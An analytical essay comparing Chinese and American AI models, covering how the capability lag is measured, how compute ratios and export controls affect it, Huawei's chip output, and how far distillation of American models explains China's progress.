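The private figure could be too high for reasons other than tuning. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. Developers also have unequal access to some private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have raised its models' scores. And if evaluators test more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

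PortBench avoids some of these problems. CAISI wrote the test, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on chips it rented. It first checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.AI had reported on two public exams. The gap on PortBench was still very large, and bad hosting is unlikely to explain that gap.

Two writers who followed the release of Kimi K3 also suspected that it was tuned to benchmarks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, wrote in *Import AI 465* that the model was brittle in a way that suggested it had been trained around popular benchmarks, somewhat weakening its general ability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that it did better on benchmarks than in practice and that, after correcting for this, it was about as good as expected for a Chinese model of its size. American developers tune to benchmarks too, so the private tests are evidence only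 that Chinese developers do it more or get more from it.

### Other reasons the figures disagree

GLM-5.2's measured lag depends heavily on the test. In the American and British government tests, it ranged from four to almost seven months. Its developer, Z.AI, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months.

Indexes that combine many tests don't remove the problem. Scaling01 calculated an unofficial ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Comparing Kimi K3 with the American models scoring just above and below it gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while comparing lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same two methods gave 1.2 to 1.6 months and 2.9 months, respectively.

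Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and the index's makers choose the weights. This weighting is reasonable for a guide to everyday usefulness, but it also means that a developer who concentrates on those tasks can climb quickly. When scaling01 extended the trends on both indexes, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on ECI.

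Percentage gaps are harder still to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 10 to 15 percent behind on average over the year to spring 2026, then 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent on 9 October and called it the lowest on record. Two weeks later, just before the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model was 12 points, or about a fifth, below the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. A percentage gap also shrinks as both sides approach the top of an easy test. Two models that score 60 and 80 today might score 95 and 98 next year even if the weaker one is still just as many months behind.

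Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to get a model's best performance. CAISI worded mathematics questions for GLM-5.2 as Z.AI recommends, and the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower without that wording. UK AISI made no special effort to adapt its setup to open models and thinks it probably underestimates them slightly.

The amount of computation matters more. In a study by Lyptus Research that The Decoder covered, open models trailed by about 5.7 months in the length of cybersecurity task they could complete. When the study raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens per task to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Time horizons in the study doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. An evaluator could therefore create or erase a lag by giving one country's models more tokens than the other's,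 which is why CAISI controls the budget. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists 150 million output tokens for that model's run through the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so the model's high score partly reflects how much it reasoned.

### What counts as a release, and as Chinese

Published lags measure the time between release dates, but a company may have a model long before outsiders can use it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. Alibaba's Qwen3 was three months behind o3 counting from the release, and seven counting from the announcement. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers presumably have internal models too, but they often release them quickly, and scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing delays American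 releases by about a month. If so, the lag between the two sides' internal models is longer than the lag between their products.

CAISI's comparisons include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Epoch AI had no official ECI score for it when Kimi K3 came out. Scaling01 estimated the score at 161, well above K3's, but adding it would not have changed K3's lag, which depends on when an American model first reached K3's level. It would matter for estimating how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 projected 11 months based on the overall Chinese trend and about nine based on Moonshot's own. Both forecasts assume that the trends continue.

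Finally, Epoch AI's shorter figures and UK AISI's results are about open-weight models. In 2026 these have usually been a fair substitute for Chinese models, because the best open models have been Chinese and the best Chinese models mostly open. Restricting the analysis of 17 benchmarks to Chinese open models hardly changed the results as far back as July 2024. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer than the open-model lag, because Meta, an American company, made some of the strongest open models. Epoch AI's average of seven months for China goes back to 2023 and includes lags of up to 14 months, so comparing it with the later figure of four months for open models can't show that China nearly halved its lag.

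### Bounded, but not shown to be steady

Since early 2025, nearly all the broad measurements have put the best Chinese models between three and ten months behind. Nobody has found them a year behind in that period, and the claims that they have caught up rely on particular public benchmarks. The measurements disagree about the trend. UK AISI found the lag shrinking in cybersecurity, the benchmark analysis found it growing since R1, and Epoch AI's figure for open models rose from three months to four. These methods would probably agree on the direction if China were quickly catching up or falling further behind.

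A steady lag would also have to return to its usual level after a disturbance, and the record contains no clear example of that. The large change is the fall from 14 months to about four by early 2025, which looks like catching up. The seven-month average combines that period with what came after, so the lag may not tend to return to seven months.

DeepSeek R1 is the closest thing to a test of whether the lag tends to return to a steady value. It brought Chinese models unusually close to American ones, and the lag then lengthened again, as we would expect if the steady value were longer than the lag at R1's release. But American developers were also using much more reinforcement learning at the time, and faster American progress would have lengthened the lag even if it had no tendency to return to an earlier level.

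The largest swings in the gap are weak evidence that it returns to a steady level. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best closed model when Moonshot launched it in late October 2026, while the previous best open-weight model had been 12 points behind. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which also gives a lag of 93 days on a different index. These swings follow the timing of product launches and are much faster than the catch-up process, in which half of a disturbance takes about eight months to fade at the illustrative rate of k = 1.

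Detecting a real return would require running the same private agent tests on both countries' best models for a couple of years, with equal budgets. CAISI comes closest to this, but its set of tests changed between DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. The evidence so far suggests that the lag has stayed within limits for almost two years, but it doesn't show whether something is holding the lag there or the two countries just happened to improve at similar speeds.

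## How much does greater computing power widen the American lead?

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, yet China's lag has stayed within limits for almost two years. This is consistent with the usual rules of thumb about training, under which a constant ratio of American to Chinese computing power produces a constant lag, and the lag keeps growing only if the ratio does. Much of the argument over American chip controls is therefore about whether they can raise that ratio.

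### How computation becomes capability

During pretraining, engineers track the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation:

L = E + a / C^b

C is the number of calculations in the training run, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to real training runs. The exponent b determines how quickly the returns diminish.

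If b is 0.15, an assumption close to the values researchers have found for language models, ten times the computation removes 29 percent of the avoidable loss (everything above E). If the avoidable loss starts at 100, a tenfold increase in computation brings it to 71, a hundredfold increase to 50 and a thousandfold increase to 35. The third tenfold increase requires a hundred times as much additional computation as the first and reduces the loss by about half as much.

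Reinforcement learning uses computing power differently from pretraining because the model has to produce its own training material. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters makes eight attempts at each of a million tasks, writing 100,000 tokens per attempt. Producing those tokens and then training on them takes about 3 × 10^23 calculations. Pretraining the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24, so reinforcement learning adds about 5 percent. But if the tasks become ten times as long and twice as numerous, as they might for an agent that works for hours, reinforcement learning takes more calculations than pretraining.

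While reinforcement learning uses only a small share of training compute, even a company short of chips can scale it up tenfold. Once it uses the largest share, another tenfold increase takes several times as many chips. The shift to reinforcement learning may therefore have given Chinese developers a period of progress that required few extra chips and that they can't repeat. More chips also don't speed up every part of training. If one attempt at a task takes a day, extra chips allow more attempts in parallel, but each still takes a day.

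Companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. Suppose one company has ten times as many chips as its rival but uses 60 percent of them to serve customers, while the rival uses 20 percent. The larger company then has only five times as much computing power left for research and training.

### How much each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The estimate relies on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count, of GPU clusters in May 2025, put the American share at about three quarters and China's at 15 percent. The methods are too different to show that China's share has fallen by a third.

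Not all forecasters expect China's share of computing power to fall. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11 percent, measured by the electricity that data centres use, and assumes it will be 15 percent by 2031. Measuring by electricity overstates the computing power of a country whose chips do less work per watt.

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site.

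Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train, making it one of the largest known runs at the time. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 or more GPUs each did 10^15 useful calculations a second for 100 days, its run took at least 8.6 × 10^26. China's DeepSeek reported that V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations for pretraining. Grok 4 took about 150 times as many, but it came out seven months later and its total includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

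A country's share of computing power doesn't show how much a particular developer can use. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI has pointed out, and Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries.

### What a tenfold advantage is worth

Loss is hard to translate into useful abilities, so it helps to convert computing power into time. Suppose training runs grow 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's total computing power, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. (The second figure is an assumption, close to older estimates for pretraining.) Together, these are equivalent to about ten times as much computation each year. If developers in both countries know the same methods, a developer with a tenth of another's computing power is a year behind.

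| American advantage in computing power | Lag it would produce (months) |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 |
| 5 times | 8.4 |
| 7 times | 10.1 |
| 10 times | 12.0 |
| 26 times | 17.0 |
| 100 times | 24.0 |

A sevenfold advantage in computing power, roughly the ratio between the national shares, would produce a lag of ten months. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months since 2023. The two figures are reasonably close for such a crude calculation, but their agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence, because American and Chinese developers could use quite different shares of their computing power for training.

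The lag in this calculation depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It would be ten months if China had one million chips and the United States seven million, and still ten months if each had a hundred times as many. Halving China's computing power would add 3.6 months to the lag once. The lag would keep growing only if the ratio kept rising.

### Why the margin did not grow

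Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, found it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones when their developers had so much more computing power for training and research. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says this has been especially surprising since the middle of 2025. (By 2026, this was close to a comparison between American and Chinese models.)

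The table makes this less surprising. Even if Epoch AI's two counts are comparable, the ratio rose only from five in May 2025 to about seven in October 2026. That should have added less than two months to the lag, an increase that existing measurements could easily miss.

Chinese developers have also used their chips efficiently. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to pretrain. Five months later, DeepSeek V3 matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the computation. One reason is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Careful selection of training data can also help. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American open model that comes close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer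 parameters.

But DeepSeek published V3's design, and an American company can use the same design with far more chips. An efficiency gain that everyone adopts doesn't change the ratio of computing power between the two countries. It can still shorten the lag, because faster overall progress lets the follower reach any given score sooner. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, a sevenfold advantage in chips would give a lead of less than seven months.

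How quickly Chinese developers learn American methods probably matters more. If they learned each new method six months late, the table's ten months would become almost thirteen. Some methods reach China sooner than that, as reasoning models did with DeepSeek R1. Lambert expects copying to become harder with agents. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the most valuable part of an agent's training is now the simulated workplaces and tasks it practises on, which a company can easily keep to itself.

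Distillation can also replace some computation, since a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls, though Lambert doubts that changes in distillation will decide the balance between the two countries.

There is also a delay between buying chips and releasing the models they train. When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the chips running today were not running a year ago. A model released this autumn may have finished pretraining before many of those new chips were switched on. Any recent increase in the American advantage would therefore show up mainly in the models of 2027. This explanation can't be checked yet, and it only works if the ratio has been rising.

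A fairly constant ratio of American to Chinese computing power, combined with quickly shared methods, would keep the American lead flat, so the flat lead of 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that computing power has stopped mattering.

### What the chip controls bar

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. It measures a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion calculations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The newer B300 can do 13,500 trillion calculations per second with 4-bit numbers, so it scores 54,000.

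The United States has loosened its controls on chips in the middle of this range. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The resulting rule, issued in January 2026, covers chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for these chips and now decides case by case. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, exporters have to certify that American buyers have enough supply and that the customer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. The B300 remains far above the 21,000 limit.

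Beijing has been reluctant to let Chinese companies buy the H200. They need its approval, Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that, as of spring 2026, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

Smuggling is one of several other ways Chinese companies have obtained the better chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Trade statistics suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

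Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS has required a licence for these sales since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is. But in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide licences, which left many people unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) discusses whether Chinese companies used this uncertainty to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

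Renting chips was simpler. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Thailand bought them, and a Chinese developer paid to use them over the internet. The old rules did not apply because the chips were never exported to a Chinese company. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to McGuire's interview with the Council on Foreign Relations.

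### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the controls to what a data centre does with its chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of those companies. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

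"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is about 750 H100s or 220 B300s, less than 1 percent of the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese developer could still rent enough for experiments or a small model. The rule adds up the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network, so the developer can't avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten linked sites.

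Suppose a Thai company legally bought 20,000 chips for a Japanese customer, lost the contract, and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer. It needs a licence to do so. Companies that were already serving Chinese developers before 19 November 2026 have until 17 February 2027 to get one. A company that operates without the required licence faces "future export restrictions", which could prevent it from buying more American chips.

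The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies building data centres in these countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

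Computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, is exempt. The exemption will be difficult to police because the same chips can also train agents. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

It is too early to see any effect on models. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a developer rents half of its computing power abroad, then loses that half and can't replace it, its lag grows by 3.6 months under the earlier rule of thumb. The share rented abroad is unknown for most companies, and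 licences or evasion could reduce the loss.

### What Chinese chips can replace

Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, the equivalent of 880,000 H100s compared with 23 million.

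Huawei's main short-term problem is memory. An AI processor needs a constant supply of data, which it gets from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half use a slower type of memory.

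Epoch AI estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that to only 11 percent, and at that point processors would limit Huawei. American export controls keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

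Chinese chips are a closer substitute for Nvidia's in serving customers than in training. A chip must read a lot of data from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often matters more than processor speed. One version of Huawei's Ascend 950 may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, if Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for the Huawei chip is right. A developer could therefore serve customers with Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for training, although Huawei's total output would be small even when measured by memory speed.

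Training a large model is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026. But congestion can delay data moving between distant parts of such a system, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the system works. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

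There are signs that training on Chinese chips is improving. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. A single successful run wouldn't show how much it cost or how often it broke down. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to use Chinese ones, despite the drawbacks, when they have to. As they do, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, so export controls may be helping Huawei's software improve faster.

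### Do the controls preserve the lead?

McGuire argues that the United States should tighten its restrictions on China's access to American computing power, because distillation lets Chinese companies skip only part of training. In McGuire's view, the government probably can't stop distillation completely, but it can make the rest of training as hard as possible by cutting off that computing power. McGuire sees the Chinese model Kimi K3 as evidence that China is becoming more reliant on American technology.

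Anthropic made a similar case in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May 2026. In one scenario, democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 because governments tightened the controls on chips and disrupted distillation. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier because governments failed to act or loosened the controls. Anthropic warns that the chance to secure the lead may not last. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs.

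Some of the numbers support the case for export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That fits Epoch AI's production estimates. If China began the year with 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Huawei added 880,000, it would have about 2.6 million. Three million H200s, each about equal to an H100, would more than double that total and, by the earlier rule of thumb, shorten China's lag by about four months. But the Council overstates Huawei's disadvantage when it says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. A hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will make this year.

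Graylin argues that the United States can't keep its lead in capability by denying China computing power. He says the lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington steadily tightened export controls. He adds that the controls push China to build its own chips, which will leave the United States with less leverage later. But he concedes that restrictions on Huawei and Chinese chip factories have limited them in the near term, and that controls could gain time in a conflict.

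The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Most measurements from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months, rather than two to three. More importantly, Chinese developers had stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips throughout the period, so the shrinking gap doesn't show what would happen if they lost access. Nor does it show whether China would have caught up completely without export controls.

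Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* supports parts of both positions. It finds that export controls hold China's total computing power well below America's, and that China's leading developers have repeatedly named computing power as a core constraint. It also finds that China has responded by concentrating on cheap models and widespread use, where it needs fewer chips. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, to a lack of capital as well as to export controls. Lifting the controls would not get chips to start-ups that can't afford them.

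The controls have probably lengthened the lag, though nobody can measure the effect well. They have not made the lag grow steadily, but they have never been tight enough to show whether they could. If China had to rely on Huawei for all its new chips, the American advantage in new computing power would be about 26 to 1 at this year's production rates and about 100 to 1 at the rates Epoch AI expects in 2028. In the table, those ratios correspond to lags of 17 months and two years. The real effect would be smaller at first, because the chips already in China would keep working and other Chinese companies make chips too. But the ratio would rise every year, and even Chinese developers who know all the latest methods could fall steadily further behind.

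## How much of China's catching up depends on distilling American models?

Washington and Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, has helped China catch up. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official said industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has measured distillation's share, but the timing of China's gains suggests it helped without being the main cause.

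### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. Its engineers collect 20,000 descriptions of real faults and have an American agent work on each one. They save the agent's commands, any reasoning it shows and the finished repair, then discard the records whose repairs fail testing. They train the student on the remaining records. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, works much like pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's next token.

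A distillation project can be quite small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep the answer to a difficult, expensive query and train on it again.

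A teacher model can also grade the student model's work or write practice tasks for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces scores for reinforcement learning, and developers using Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that distilled material can therefore enter at every stage of training.

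Distillation uses little text compared with pretraining. In February 2026, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese developers. If each produced 2,000 tokens (a guess), the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2 percent of DeepSeek V3's pretraining data. Those tokens would cost around $1.3 million at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. Distillation on this scale could supply much of the material for the training that follows pretraining, but it can't replace pretraining itself.

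Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers of getting around these restrictions with fraudulent accounts and resellers that hide who the customer is.

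### What the student learns

Answers, formats and working habits transfer well. If the teacher always runs the tests before reporting that it is done, a student trained on records of its work will tend to do so too. Distillation works badly for tasks the teacher fails, because there is no correct example to copy. If the teacher succeeds once in twenty attempts, the developer can keep the successful attempt, but only if it can tell which one it was.

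Errors also compound over long tasks. If a student model gets 99 percent of steps right and any wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a ten-step job about 90 percent of the time but a hundred-step job only about 37 percent of the time. Records of the teacher's successes don't help much, since they seldom show how to recover from the student's mistakes. The student can learn to recover through reinforcement learning, which requires chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading American developers, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available to train it.

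OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a test of how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's reasoning. OpenAI trained students from the same base model on a teacher's coding and defensive security work. Some got the exact reasoning, while others got the summaries that customers see, along with the final answers. The students with the exact reasoning mostly scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). After a light round of reinforcement learning, they still led when every student could reason at length, but the students trained on summaries scored slightly higher when the computing budget was small. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less useful, but a developer can still learn a good deal from summaries.

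Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general rankings but did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, while Anthropic's safeguards blocked answers about advanced attacks. This is plausible, but Z.AI's GLM-5.2 also fell far behind at rewriting programs in another language, which American models do for anyone who asks. OpenAI found that student models learned attacking skills from purely defensive examples, so the blocked answers should have hurt K3 less than if attack and defense were separate skills. A general weakness on long, difficult tasks would explain both Chinese models' results.

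### Other spillovers

In the catch-up model, k is the rate at which Chinese developers gain from being behind, and distillation accounts for only part of it. Distillation requires access to a rival's running model or a collection of its outputs. Most other spillovers require neither, so American developers can't stop them by banning accounts.

Published papers spread methods. Z.AI, for example, has adopted an efficient design that DeepSeek published, and Chinese developers can use American papers in the same way. Open weights, such as those of Meta's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, give a developer a trained model to start from. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that rarely gets into papers, such as which expensive experiments failed. Every customer can see a product's ideas, and sometimes the code is public too. Alibaba built its coding agent Qwen Code on Gemini CLI, which Google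 had released as open source.

Sometimes a rival can reproduce a capability just from knowing that it is possible. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published the reinforcement learning method behind it. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that may have included answers from those models.

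Chinese developers also make their own discoveries, which count towards h, the progress in the model that doesn't depend on being behind. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee that distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He cited research papers that American researchers recognise as genuine innovations, and named smuggled chips and rented overseas computing power as other reasons Chinese developers have stayed close.

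### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic published counts for three developers on 23 February. In a June letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign against it. The table combines these counts.

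| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning in agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts of exchanges. The counts are minimums and cover different periods. Alibaba's covers only 22 April to 5 June 2026. Even so, the amount of copying doesn't match the quality of the models. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a very small basis for a frontier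 model, although DeepSeek may have used other American models more heavily.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training a model. Anthropic's best evidence is that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A developer that can switch models so quickly benefits from each American release almost immediately, so those releases can help China keep the lag short.

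In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

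The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, including GPT-5, which came out that August. DeepSeek kept updating both models that year, so the agencies may mean later versions. But distilling GPT-5 can't explain how the original R1 came so close to the frontier. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so the advisory doesn't distinguish evading a ban from using an open model.

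Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a more modest claim in April. He wrote that the copied models don't match the full capabilities of the American ones but can sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The two claims are compatible, since a company could rely heavily on distillation and still remain behind.

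Timing is the strongest evidence against distillation as the main cause. Using Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023. The gap had shrunk to about 3 points by January 2025 and grown to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns to late 2024 onwards, so most of the narrowing happened before then, and the gap grew while the campaigns were under way. But earlier distillation may have gone unrecorded, since developers around the world were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Faster American progress could also have widened the gap after R1 even if distillation was helping Chinese developers.

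### How China has replied

At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who described the exchange to Reuters. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

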